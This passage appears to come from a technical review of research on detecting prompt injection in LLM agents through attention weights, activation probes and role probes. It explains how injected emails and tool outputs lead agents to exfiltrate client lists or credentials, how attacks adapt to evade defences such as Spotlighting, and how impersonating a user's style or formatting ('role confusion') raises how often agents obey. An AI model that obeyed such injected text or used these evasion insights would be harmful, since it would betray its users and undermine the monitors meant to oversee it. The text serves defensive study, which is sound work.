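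Attention Tracker caught 87% of the Beam Search attacks and 69% of the Actor Critic attacks, with a false alarm rate of 10%. That 10% is the highest rate Shi and colleagues report for any single harmless email, so the average may have been lower. But attacks are rare in real email, so a rate near 10% would produce far more false alarms than detected attacks. A stricter threshold produced few false alarms but detected Actor Critic attacks poorly. In the same test, ShieldGemma, which classifies the text alone, had a high detection rate and no false alarms.

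The scores of harmless and malicious emails formed clearly different distributions, so the distraction effect isn't limited to the original templates. But the distributions overlapped, and an AUROC near 1 on simple attacks poorly predicted how many false alarms an operator would get on harder ones.

The attackers in this test also hadn't adapted to Attention Tracker. Shi and colleagues let attackers adapt to other defences on Gemini 2.0. One was Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. The Actor Critic attack succeeded against it 18% of the time at first, and 82% of the time after adapting to it. Attention Tracker might also be less effective against attacks adapted to it.

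### Long tool outputs

A more serious problem appeared when Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the detector on AgentDojo with the same five models. They read the attention weights at the step where the agent processes the tool output containing the injection. When they chose heads using generated sentences, as in the original method, the average AUROC was 0.57, not much better than guessing, with a range from 0.39 on Qwen2 to 0.83 on Gemma 2. They had only 51 AgentDojo samples, so the exact values are uncertain.

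Length is one likely reason. If each token in a 4,000-token tool output receives a weight of 0.0001, the output takes up 0.4 of a head's total weight of 1 without any token standing out. Hung and colleagues had tested this by giving Llama 3 longer and longer data under the same instruction, and the focus score fell only slightly. But in the AgentDojo test, where tool outputs are long and highly structured, Llama 3's scores for harmless and attacked runs largely overlapped. Kawasaki and Lee think the length and composition of the input are the critical factor, but they didn't test the two separately.

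Attention to the request can also drop harmlessly when the agent has to look up a value, such as the account number on a bill. The same situation misleads CausalArmor. Attention may also stay on the request during an attack. For example, AgentDojo's usual template tells the agent to do the attacker's task first and then return to the original one, so the agent can follow the injection while still attending to the user's request.

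The direction of the shift also varied. Kawasaki and Lee found that nearly all of Qwen2 1.5B's attention heads attended less to the instruction during attacks from deepset, but 41.7% attended more during attacks from AgentDojo. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards the heads that attend more, though a consistent rise would be just as useful for detection as a consistent fall.

Their alternative, AttnDA, uses all the heads and gives each one a weight:

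weight = (attack mean − normal mean) / (attack variance + normal variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The full formula also includes a small correction to keep the weights stable. A head gets a large weight if attacks change its focus score a lot compared with the score's normal variation, and the sign shows whether the score rises or falls. The detector multiplies each head's focus score by its weight and adds up the results. The table gives average AUROCs for the five models, with the detector trained on either the generated sentences or other examples from the test dataset.

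| Test dataset | Attention Tracker: generated sentences, same dataset | AttnDA: generated sentences, same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57, 0.62 | 0.62, 0.94 |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 0.72, 0.95 | 0.83, 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject (email) | 0.89, 0.93 | 0.84, 0.89 |

AttnDA's 0.94 on AgentDojo shows that the attention weights contain information about the attacks, even in long tool outputs. The 95% interval is wide, about 0.84 to 1.00, but excludes Attention Tracker's 0.62. An operator needs labelled attacks from a similar agent to get that result, because AttnDA reached only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo after training on any of the other three datasets. Hung and colleagues described their method as training-free and claimed that the important heads are the same across datasets. Kawasaki and Lee object that choosing the heads is itself a form of training,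 and their results suggest that the choice doesn't transfer from short texts to agents.

The score of 0.89 on LLMail-Inject looks more encouraging for the supplier's email, because that dataset contains competition attacks on a simulated email assistant. But the dataset had no harmless emails, so Kawasaki and Lee made some by having GPT-4o mini delete the injection from each attack. This sometimes left only a few words, and part of the score could come from the difference in length between the harmless emails and the attacks.

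### Where the instruction ends

Any version of the focus score requires the detector to know which tokens belong to the instruction and which to the data. Kawasaki and Lee found two errors in how Attention Tracker's published code located these tokens. For most of the models, the code put two start-of-text markers at the beginning of the input instead of one, which shifted every later token by one position. It also counted one token too many when measuring the instruction and the data. With the errors corrected, the results on deepset were close to the originals, except that Llama 3's result dropped from 0.99 to 0.92.

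The published code also computes a different score from the one in the paper. It divides the weight on the instruction by the combined weight on the instruction and the data, which leaves out the weight on formatting tokens. If a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the start-of-text marker, 0.3 on the instruction and 0.1 on the data (invented values), its score is 0.3 by the paper's formula and 0.75 by the code's. A threshold chosen for one formula would not work for the other.

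It is harder to decide what counts as the instruction when the model is an agent, because its input also includes a system prompt and its own earlier reasoning and tool calls. Kawasaki and Lee counted the user's task as the instruction and the tool's result as the data, and left out the system prompt. In a deployed agent, someone would have to decide whether attention to the system prompt is a good sign. The application can record which text came from a tool, but not which part of a user's request is a pasted email.

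Detection also adds some overhead. Hung and colleagues call it negligible because the model computes its attention weights anyway. Kawasaki and Lee likewise measured a delay of only a few milliseconds, but saving the weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens. The standard method saves a weight for every pair of tokens in every head. Since the detectors need only the weights from the last token, a better implementation could avoid most of this memory increase.

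### Finding the injected words

A low focus score warns an operator about the supplier's email but doesn't identify the offending line. More recent tools use attention to locate it. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) starts from an output already known to be bad and looks for the text that produced it. Wang, Geng and colleagues found two problems with simply averaging the attention from the output's tokens to each passage. Only a few tokens in an influential passage receive much attention, so the average hides them. And when several passages push the model towards the same output, the attention is split between them.

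AttnTrace therefore averages only the most-attended tokens in each passage. It also repeats the calculation on random selections of passages and averages the results. This should help when an injected line appears in two emails, where leave-one-out attribution fails, because many of the selections will include only one of them. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, 95% of the passages AttnTrace picked out were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious passages. TracLLM, which removes passages and measures the change in the output's probability, scored 80% on both measures and took more than 100 seconds per case, compared with about 10 for AttnTrace. Attention Tracker detected injections in long inputs better when Wang and colleagues first used AttnTrace to pick out the few most influential passages.

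*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea before an agent acts. It measures the attention from a proposed action to all the outside text, then extracts the short stretches with the most attention, along with the words around them. A second language model reads these extracts with the user's task, the action and a list of rules, and decides whether they contain an injection. One rule allows instructions that the agent needs for the task, which would cover the to-do list that the user asked it to follow.

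With AgentDojo's usual template, AgentWatcher lowered the attack success rate from 22% to 1%, while completion of harmless tasks fell only from 73% to 71%. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, the success rate fell from 31% to 2%. Much of the improvement may come from the second model, which Wang and colleagues had trained on 20,000 examples. AgentWatcher uses attention only to choose what that model reads, so harmless text that draws attention for good reason, such as a bill, need not cause a false alarm.

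*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes Rennervate, a defence that classifies every token of the outside text. A small neural network estimates whether each token is part of an injection, using the attention that token receives from up to the first 32 tokens of the reply, in all heads and layers. Rennervate then smooths the estimates across neighbouring tokens, raises an alarm if more than five in a row look injected, and can delete those tokens. On Llama 3 it classified 99.4% of test cases correctly, against 83.2% for Attention Tracker. The comparison favours Rennervate, because its 100,000 training examples came from the same collection as the test cases. Deleting the flagged tokens reduced attack success from 60.8% to 0.2%.

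Most of these injections were simple questions, such as the name of the first month, and none tried to make an agent call a tool. Rennervate also did worse on unfamiliar data. In the worst case, with Llama 3, it missed 35.3% of attacks, and 23.9% still succeeded after it had deleted what it found. Automated attackers that revised their text after each failure succeeded in 9% and 19% of cases on Llama 3, depending on the method, and hardly ever on the other four models. Deletion sometimes spoiled the user's task, particularly grammar correction, where a single wrong token matters. Since Rennervate reads attention from the reply, an application would have to hold back the start of each reply until the check was complete. When Rennervate used only the first token, its accuracy on one model was about 81%, compared with 98% for the full version.

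Injected text can also be located with a detector instead of attention. *PromptLocate* (2025) divides the text into segments and uses an adapted injection detector to identify those with injected instructions. In its tests, it was much more accurate than general attribution methods. According to the AttnTrace paper, PromptLocate would not work against planted falsehoods, which contain no instruction, and its design isn't suited to very long inputs.

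### Whether attention explains the response

Hung and colleagues attribute the model's obedience to the shift in attention, but their evidence is a correlation. An attention weight doesn't measure what information the head takes from a token's position, or whether later layers use it. After a few layers, the activations at one token also include information from the tokens before it. AgentWatcher relies on this, since punctuation marks and similar tokens often collect information from a passage and receive far more attention than their own meaning would justify. A head that attends to the full stop after the injected line may be getting information from the whole line. The line could also influence the reply through tokens in between, with little direct attention from the last token.

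A better test would be to force the distracted heads' attention back onto the user's request. If the model then returned to its task, the shift would be part of the cause. If it still sent the client list, the shift would only accompany an attack that worked in some other way. Hung and colleagues cite earlier work that controls a model's output by adjusting its attention, so such an experiment seems feasible, but they didn't run one.

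AttnTrace's results are better evidence that attention and influence are related, because attention often led to the passages that had produced the bad output. They don't show that attention weights account for the model's choice, and the AgentWatcher paper calls it an oversimplification to assume that an injection must draw attention away from the user's task. The AgentDojo results support that criticism. The correlation also changes with the setting, since the attention heads that reveal an attack in a short text are mostly different from those that reveal one in an agent's tool output.

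Shi and colleagues regard Attention Tracker as a first step towards a more exact method. A computer's processor keeps a pointer to the instruction it is carrying out, and they suspect that language models trained to follow instructions have an internal equivalent. If researchers could find it, a detector could check directly whether the model was carrying out the user's request or a line in the supplier's email. They offer no experiment to support this hypothesis.

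## Can a classifier find an injection in the model's activations?

A pointer to the current instruction is still a hypothesis, but Abdelnabi and colleagues had already built a detector, TaskTracker, on a looser version of the idea. They treat the activations of the last token in the input as a representation of the task the model is about to carry out. If a user asks for a summary and the supplier's email includes a request for the client list, those activations should change differently than if the email only covered delivery dates. TaskTracker uses a probe to recognise the difference.

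### Activations before and after the outside text

TaskTracker reads the last token's activations once when the model has only the user's task, and again when it has the task and the outside text. It then subtracts the first reading from the second:

difference = activations(task + outside text) − activations(task)

For both readings, TaskTracker wraps the input in a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. It takes the activations just before the list would start, so the model never writes the list. On Mistral 7B, the linear probe did about as well without the template. Without it, an application could take both readings from the model's normal run, with almost no extra computation.

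The subtraction gives each conversation its own baseline. Activations reflect many things besides an injection, including what the user asked for. Suppose that one activation usually rises when the model reads an injected instruction (the numbers here are invented). For a user who wants a translation, it starts at 0.4 and reaches 1.3 after a document containing an injection. For a user who wants a summary, it starts at 1.5 and reaches 1.6 after a harmless document. The final value is higher in the harmless conversation, so any threshold on that value that flags the injection also flags the harmless document. The changes are 0.9 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 on the change separates them. The baseline matters because no training set will cover every task users might request.

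Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a linear probe on these differences, one layer at a time. They also trained a small neural network to turn the activations into embeddings, so that the embedding stays close to that of the user's task after harmless text and moves away after an injection. The distance between the two embeddings is the score.

The training data came from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The training set had 418,110 clean examples and the same number with an instruction inserted at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph. The inserted instructions were harmless, such as trivia questions and everyday writing tasks. The test set had 31,134 examples of each kind, and its injections included coding tasks, harmful requests and jailbreaks, none of which the probe had seen in training.

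Inserting an instruction makes a paragraph longer, so the probe could have learned to rely on length. But a probe that did so would have done badly on the test set, where clean examples usually have several paragraphs and most injections are in single paragraphs.

The linear probe reached an AUROC above 0.99 on all six models, which had between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters. The AUROC varied by layer. On Llama 3 8B, it was 0.738 at the first layer, 0.994 at layer 23 and 0.972 at the last. On Llama 3 70B, it peaked at 0.994 and fell to 0.933 in the final layers. The amount of training data mattered much less, since a probe trained on 5% of the data reached an AUROC of 0.9986.

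The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft, also tested TaskTracker on the company's private collection of about 13,000 harder examples, including long documents, unusual encodings, tool use and synthetic emails. Its AUROC was 0.934, below the 0.959 of a proprietary text classifier trained on similar data. After retraining on the same data, TaskTracker reached 0.989. An operator with unusual documents would probably need to retrain it too.

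### A question in the text or a question for the model

Ordinary documents contain questions that nobody expects the model to answer. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested whether TaskTracker would flag these by putting the same questions into paragraphs in two ways. One version included an instruction to answer the question. In the other, GPT-4 worked the question into the paragraph, for example by asking what the capital of France is and then answering that it is Paris.

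On Phi-3 3.8B, the AUROC for separating the two versions was 0.618 at the first layer and 0.577 at layer 7, not much better than guessing. At layers 15, 23 and 31 it was between 0.989 and 0.997. The later layers therefore carry information about how the text uses the question, as well as its presence. However, every injected question followed the same stock phrase, and the natural ones could come with their answers, so the probe may have responded to one of these differences. The test also didn't include instructions meant for other people, such as the note asking colleagues to bring a laptop.

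Abdelnabi and colleagues also asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations, which are full of requests addressed to a model in an earlier session. With no warning about the requests, the average distance between embeddings was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean text and 1.57 for injections. An emphatic warning to ignore the requests reduced the average to 0.54. The distance therefore depends on the surrounding prompt as well as the text itself. The researchers think it reflects which instructions the model is likely to act on. But in another of their tests, the distances were about the same for injections that the model carried out, rejected or ignored, so a large distance doesn't mean that the attack has worked.

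They say it is unclear what the activations capture. The probe might be detecting the meaning of the tasks, or something more structural, such as an instruction in a place where the model has otherwise been given only data. Some early layers already give high AUROCs, which suggests a structural signal, but the experiment with natural questions suggests that the probe detects meaning.

### Looking for any instruction at all

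Two detectors from 2025 examine the outside text without the user's task. Zou, Liu and colleagues (*PIShield*, 2025) built the first by giving Llama 3.1 8B the text as if it were a user's message and recording the last token's activations at every layer. They trained a linear probe on each layer and kept the one that did best on a validation set. PIShield needs one pass through the model and takes about 0.03 seconds per text, compared with 0.5 seconds for TaskTracker.

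PIShield was trained to tell clean text from text with an inserted instruction, using 20,000 examples, half of them clean. The examples came from Wikipedia and a collection of instructions with accompanying texts, and were up to 10,000 words long. On average, PIShield flagged 0.5% of harmless texts and missed 1.4% of attacks. In the same tests, TaskTracker flagged 27% and missed 32%, and Attention Tracker flagged 33% and missed 55%. Much of the difference in false alarms came from two datasets of long documents, where TaskTracker flagged 86% and 71% of harmless texts and Attention Tracker flagged nearly all of them. TaskTracker may have done worse on these partly because its original training examples were single paragraphs.

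*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients as a second signal alongside activations. Its method, InstructDetector, pairs the outside text with the reply "Sure" and computes gradients, which measure how a slight change in each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, would affect the probability of that reply. "Sure" is a normal reply to an instruction but an odd reply to a news article, so the gradients should differ between the two.

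InstructDetector takes 4,096 activations from the last token at layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B and about 400,000 gradient values from the attention components of the same layer. It compresses the gradients to the same size as the activations, joins the two lists and passes them to a small neural network. Wen and colleagues trained it on only 200 texts, half of which had an inserted instruction. It correctly classified 99.6% of similar texts, and 96.9% when both the articles and the instructions came from new collections. TaskTracker correctly classified 89.5% on the new collections.

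Gradients added only 0.7 percentage points to accuracy on the new collections. With activations alone, accuracy was 96.2%, and pairing the text with "Hello" instead of "Sure" still gave 95.9%. Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the model, which Wen and colleagues say suits offline filtering better than settings with little computing power. For most operators, the small gain probably wouldn't justify the extra computation.

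These results show that a detector doesn't need TaskTracker's baseline to spot an inserted instruction. But without the user's task, neither method can tell an attack from a to-do list that the user asked the agent to work through. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag legitimate instructions. InstructDetector discards any document it flags, so if it wrongly flagged the supplier's email, the agent would also lose the delivery dates.

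TaskTracker has the user's task but may not do much better here, because its clean training paragraphs were ordinary Wikipedia text, with no examples of an instruction that the user had authorised. Abdelnabi and colleagues would regard this as correct behaviour, since they think a model should never execute anything it finds in data.

### Labelling each step of an agent's run

An agent may read a dozen tool outputs in one run, only one of which contains an injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (August 2026), Dong, Liu and colleagues trained probes to find that output. Each point where the agent is about to reply or call a tool is a separate example, labelled 1 if the most recent tool output contains an injection and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent does next.

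Suppose the assistant searches the mailbox, opens the supplier's email, opens the client list and then sends the list to the attacker. The example after the search is labeled 0, and the example after the email is labeled 1. After the assistant opens the client list, the label is 0 again because the latest tool output is a harmless file. The attack is about to succeed at that point, but the probe has learned to give a low score. An operator who uses such a probe has to act on the first alarm or remember it for the following steps.

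The probe reads the activations at or near the marker that opens the agent's turn, before the agent has generated anything. It is a linear probe of the usual form, p = σ(w · h + b), where p is the estimated probability of an injection. Dong and colleagues first rescale each activation by its mean and standard deviation in the training data. Training then adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss over N examples:

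loss = −(1/N) × Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is the label, which is either 1 or 0, so one of the two terms is always zero. If the probe gives a probability of 0.9 to a step with an injection, the loss for that step is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gives 0.8 to a harmless step, the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. Confident mistakes therefore have the largest effect on the weights.

Dong and colleagues built their examples from AgentDojo, combining its four applications with six attack templates and four system prompts to get 92 usable settings. They planned about 61,600 runs for each of seven models, but had the resources for only about 14,800 on the eighth and largest, Kimi K3. They trained on eight settings from the Slack and office applications. The hardest test used 16 settings from the banking and travel applications, with attack templates and system prompts that were also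 absent from the training data.

| Model | Parameters | Best layer | AUROC on the hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 7 of 24 | 0.979 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 34 of 36 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 2 of 32 | 0.934 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 billion | 20 of 24 | 0.977 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 18 of 64 | 0.936 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 53 of 60 | 0.951 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 38 of 78 | 0.948 |
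| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 92 of 93 | 0.960 |

These values come from the paper's appendix, and the main text has 0.977 for Kimi K3. The smallest model has the highest AUROC, so the signal doesn't seem to require a very capable model.

The best layer varies by model, from almost the first to almost the last. Dong and colleagues chose it by its AUROC on the hardest test, so the figures for that test show the strongest signal in each model and are somewhat higher than an operator would get. For Qwen3-8B the choice of layer hardly matters, since the average across all layers was about 0.94 to 0.95, depending on the token. For Qwen3.5-9B the average was only 0.72 to 0.84, although the probes at nearly every layer fitted the training data well. An operator who chose a layer by its training score could therefore easily pick a poor one. Dong and colleagues recommend using a separate set of labelled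 attacks to choose the layer.

### How far the probes transfer

Only two of the four attack templates in the hardest test, a fake system message and an order to ignore previous instructions, were new. One of the two training templates was the block with the user's signature, with a few lines added at the top. The remaining two test templates were the same block without those lines and a version of it with a list of tool calls. Half of the test settings therefore shared most of their attack wording with the training data, though the attacker's goals were different.

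Results from outside AgentDojo are better evidence of transfer. Without retraining, the Qwen3-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.965 on about 15,000 steps from two other agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn. The training data also didn't need to be varied. A GLM-5.2 probe trained on a single combination of application, template and system prompt reached 0.944 on the hardest test.

The Qwen3-8B probe reached 0.909 with 256 training examples and 0.976 with the full set of about 32,000. With small training sets, it did much better on familiar cases than on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that it was partly relying on shortcuts such as length or position. This gap narrowed as the training set grew. *When Benchmarks Lie* examines the problem of shortcuts by leaving out one of 18 datasets at a time.

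Dong and colleagues then made a Chinese copy of AgentDojo with the same structure. A Qwen3-8B probe trained in English had an AUROC of 0.940 on the Chinese version, and one trained in Chinese had 0.953 on the English version. When the probes were trained and tested in the same language, the figures were 0.975 and 0.976. So the probe can't depend mainly on particular English words, but it could still depend on the layout of the injections, which was the same in both versions.

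A probe's performance also depends on when the activations are read. When Dong and colleagues trained new probes on activations from the end of the agent's reasoning, the best layer scored 0.935 for Qwen3-8B and 0.837 for Qwen3.5-9B. After the agent had written its tool call, the scores fell to 0.794 and 0.712. The signal is clearest just before the agent starts its turn, when the application can still stop the agent.

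The probe can work on another model's transcript, which may be the most useful result for an operator whose agent runs on a closed model. Dong and colleagues took runs by other agents, fed the text to Qwen3-8B and applied the Qwen3-8B probe to its activations. It detected exposure about as well as probes trained on each agent's own activations. Anyone with the transcript could therefore run a small open model alongside a closed agent to detect exposure.

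### What a successful probe proves

A high AUROC on new cases shows that the activations contain information from which a simple formula can recover the label. The cases must be new because, when there are far more activations than training examples, a linear probe can generally separate those examples perfectly even if the labels are assigned at random. Wen and colleagues, for instance, use 200 training texts with 4,096 activations each.

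The formula is simple because a large neural network trained on the activations might itself compute whether the text contains an injection, and its success would then reveal little about how the language model represents one. A linear probe can only weigh and add the activations. Dong and colleagues also tried small neural networks, which on average did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar cases. If a linear probe fails, however, the information may still be present in a form that the probe can't detect.

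Even a perfectly accurate linear probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. For example, the last token's activations probably also contain the language of the supplier's email, and a probe could learn to detect it, but that wouldn't show that the assistant sent the client list because the email was in English.

When Qwen3-8B reads another agent's transcript, a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations detects that agent's exposure to an injection about as well as a probe on the agent's own activations. Qwen3-8B's activations play no part in the agent's decision, so most of what the probe needs must be available from the text. An alarm is still valuable because the operator learns that the agent has read an injection, but not why the agent acted as it did.

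Tests on base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, also help show what the probes detect. PIShield did badly at every layer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and InstructDetector's accuracy on familiar texts fell from 99.6% to 74.0% with a base model. Both teams concluded that their signal depends on a model's ability to recognise or respond to instructions. But Dong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 in the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The models and the texts both differed, so the results don't strictly conflict. AgentDojo's injections may be conspicuous enough that any competent language model represents them differently, even if it hasn't learned to follow instructions.

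To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes. One way is to remove the probe's direction during the run:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] × w

The new activations h′ have no component along w, so w · h′ is 0 and the probe gives every input the same score. If the assistant then follows injections more often, the removed information was probably helping it resist them. If it follows them just as often as before, it might not use that information, or it might have another copy in a different direction or layer.

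Dong and colleagues found some evidence that the information often has too little influence on the agent's behavior. They rewrote injections until agents obeyed them, and the probes for both models tested still had AUROCs above 0.99. They also trained probes on Qwen3-8B to predict whether an attack would eventually succeed. On the held-out tests, these had AUROCs of only 0.825 to 0.891, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for probes that detected exposure to an injection.

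## Does the model mistake injected text for its user's words or its own?

Dong and colleagues' probes detected injections that agents went on to obey, so the agents must have obeyed for some reason other than failing to register the text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose that models infer who is speaking more from how text sounds than from how the application labels it. An injected line that sounds like a user then gains a user's authority, which they call role confusion.

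The labels around each source's text are called role tags. The usual roles are system (for the system prompt), user, tool, assistant (the model's visible replies) and, in some models, the model's own written reasoning. Developers train models to follow requests in user text, to use tool text only as information, and to build on the conclusions in their own reasoning. The supplier's email arrives in tool tags, so the model should not follow the line asking for the client list.

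A model could resist that line because it registers the line as tool text, in which case the wording wouldn't matter, or because the request resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues think current models mostly rely on this resemblance, which would explain why models with near-perfect benchmark scores still fail against people who keep rewording their attacks. Behaviour alone can't show whether a model that sends the client list mistook the line for its user's words or registered the true source and obeyed anyway.

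### Training a probe on tags alone

A probe trained on ordinary conversations to measure perceived role could learn to recognise each role's writing style and ignore the role tags. User text mostly consists of questions and requests, while reasoning reads like analysis.

Ye and colleagues avoided this confound by giving every role the same text. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, one in each role's tags. An advertisement for a barbecue class, for example, has the same words in user tags as in tool tags, so any difference between the copies' activations comes from the tags.

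A text's position could still have revealed its role, because in many models the visible answer follows a block of reasoning and so comes later in the input than other text. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler of varying length in the reasoning block, added matching filler before the other roles' copies, and discarded the filler's activations.

The trained probe gives each token a probability for every role. A token's Userness is the probability of the user role, and its CoTness, named after "chain of thought", is the probability of the reasoning role. Toolness and Systemness are defined the same way. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

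### A conversation about gardening

The main demonstration uses a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, answers questions about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the visible answers. When Ye and colleagues removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85%, and its Userness was 2%. The probe was trained only on the effect of tags, yet it responded to the style of reasoning when the tags were missing or wrong.

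They then tested four open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, on messages from 200 real conversations. Users' messages placed inside tool tags, where an injection would reach an agent, still had a Userness of 76 to 88% and a Toolness below 20%. The true tag had some effect, as gpt-oss-20b's Userness fell from 99.7% to 87.6%.

Position matters as well as style. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the input had a Systemness near 100%, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at token 100 had about 5%. Models can also mistake imitated reasoning for their own, which complicates the monitoring of written reasoning. In their write-up of the paper, Ye and colleagues say the leading closed models now mostly resist this, but apparently because they have learned to distrust their own reasoning.

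The measurements don't fully support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that tags and style activate the same internal feature and that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. Many directions in the activations might separate the tags in neutral web text, and training picks one regardless of how it responds to style. Another direction could still record the true tag.

Two signals can also point in nearly the same direction but have different effects. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) compares a direction for deferring to a cited source with one for agreeing with the user. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.90 and 0.99. In three models, however, removing either direction mainly reduced the corresponding behavior.

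### From Userness to obedience

If role confusion causes injections to succeed, an agent should obey commands with higher Userness more often. To test this, Ye and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b summarise web pages while its workspace contained a file of simulated credentials. Each page contained the same command to send the file to an outside address, surrounded by text from one of 212 templates. Some templates attributed the command to a user, a tool or the assistant. Others copied the formatting of various chat systems, and some gave no hint of a role. The researchers measured Userness only on the command's own tokens.

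Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The rate rose almost steadily in between. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

Such templates might simply be better attacks for some other reason. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that includes the role each template declares:

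log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if it names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a template that names the assistant, the last two terms are zero, so the formula predicts 17% success at a Userness of 0.1 and 56% at 0.4. Naming the user raises the log-odds only as much as an extra 0.14 of Userness would. Userness therefore predicts obedience better than the declared role alone, although the evidence comes from one model, one command and ten web pages.

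In forum comments under the name charlescye, Ye argues that this correlation is evidence of causation. He compares the design to instrumental variables, a method economists use when they can't control a suspected cause directly but can vary something that influences it. Here the templates vary the perceived role while the command stays fixed. Obedience can't have caused the Userness, because Userness is measured first. Ye thinks any third factor that could produce the whole pattern would have to be the perceived role itself or part of it.

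The argument fails if the templates also affect obedience in some other way. For example, a template that presents the command as part of a tool's stored result may make it look like a record of an earlier event, which would give an agent less reason to act on it, whoever wrote it. Ye concedes that his team's tests with imitated reasoning are harder to interpret, because changing the style changes many things at once. He also calls the probe's directions "downstream measurements" of the role feature, not the vector that causes behaviour. The team's early attempts to steer a model along these directions gave good results that turned out not to be robust.

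### Imitating the format of a message

Attackers can imitate a message's structure as well as its style. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, also examine structure, meaning the markers and formatting around a message. Applications open each message with special tokens that outside text can't contain, because the software splits a typed copy into ordinary tokens. Even a two-layer transformer could identify the role of any passage by finding the most recent special token and checking the role name after it.

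Models don't necessarily learn that method. In ordinary training data, the style, formatting and special tokens nearly always indicate the same sender, so a model that relies on the wrong cue makes few mistakes for training to correct. Edelman and colleagues showed models conversations with misleading cues and asked them who had sent a particular passage. All the models often answered wrongly, both when the content was misleading and when the structure was, but they differed in which of the two they relied on more.

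When an injection imitated both, even recent models often treated it as a user's request. The researchers compared how often models carried out AgentDojo's malicious tasks when the tasks arrived in tool output and when the real user requested them. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the tasks from tool output and 28.6% of those from the user, so the source made almost no difference. It made only slightly more difference for GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 carried out about two-thirds as many tasks from tool output as from the user. The tests left the attacker's text unaltered, but a deployed tool might strip out suspicious formatting.

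Training a model to resist one cue may not protect it against the other. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist injections that imitate a user's content, but it remained vulnerable to injections that imitate structure.

Role confusion also suggests a way to detect attacks, because the application knows the true source of every passage. If a probe classifies part of the supplier's email as user text, the mismatch can trigger an alarm. Edelman and colleagues trained role probes on conversations made of random tokens, without any injections. The probes separated clean examples from imitations of users almost perfectly, with fewer false alarms on harmless data than earlier methods. An adapted role probe did less well in Gupta and Tembey's tests, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82. Such a detector would probably miss an injection that doesn't imitate anyone, such as the hint about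 more detailed information on a website, which got past AttriGuard.

### Changing the activations directly

None of these experiments alters the role signal itself to see whether behaviour changes. Researchers can do this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

*PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two landmarks. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model continues with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. Given "The Colosseum is in", it continues with "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing one token's activations at one layer with the saved ones. If the answer shifts towards Paris, those activations were enough to change it. If the answer is still Rome, the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers usually repeat this at many layers and tokens.

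*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the contrasting prompt essentially defines what a patching experiment tests. Patching with the landmark prompts can locate information about which landmark the text mentions, but not about who wrote the text.

### Is it an instruction or a note?

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, used patching to study the difference between an instruction and data. They first checked that a probe could detect this difference without relying on the format. For example, they told the model either to execute the request "Calculate 24 plus 76" or to summarise a note containing the same words, with and without quotation marks around the calculation. Using 60 calculations and other commands, and six ways of phrasing the message, they made 1,440 prompts.

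In the strictest test, the researchers reversed the relationship between role and quotation marks after training, so a probe that had learned to rely on the marks would fail. The probe's AUROC was 0.924 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.918 for Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508, about the same as guessing.

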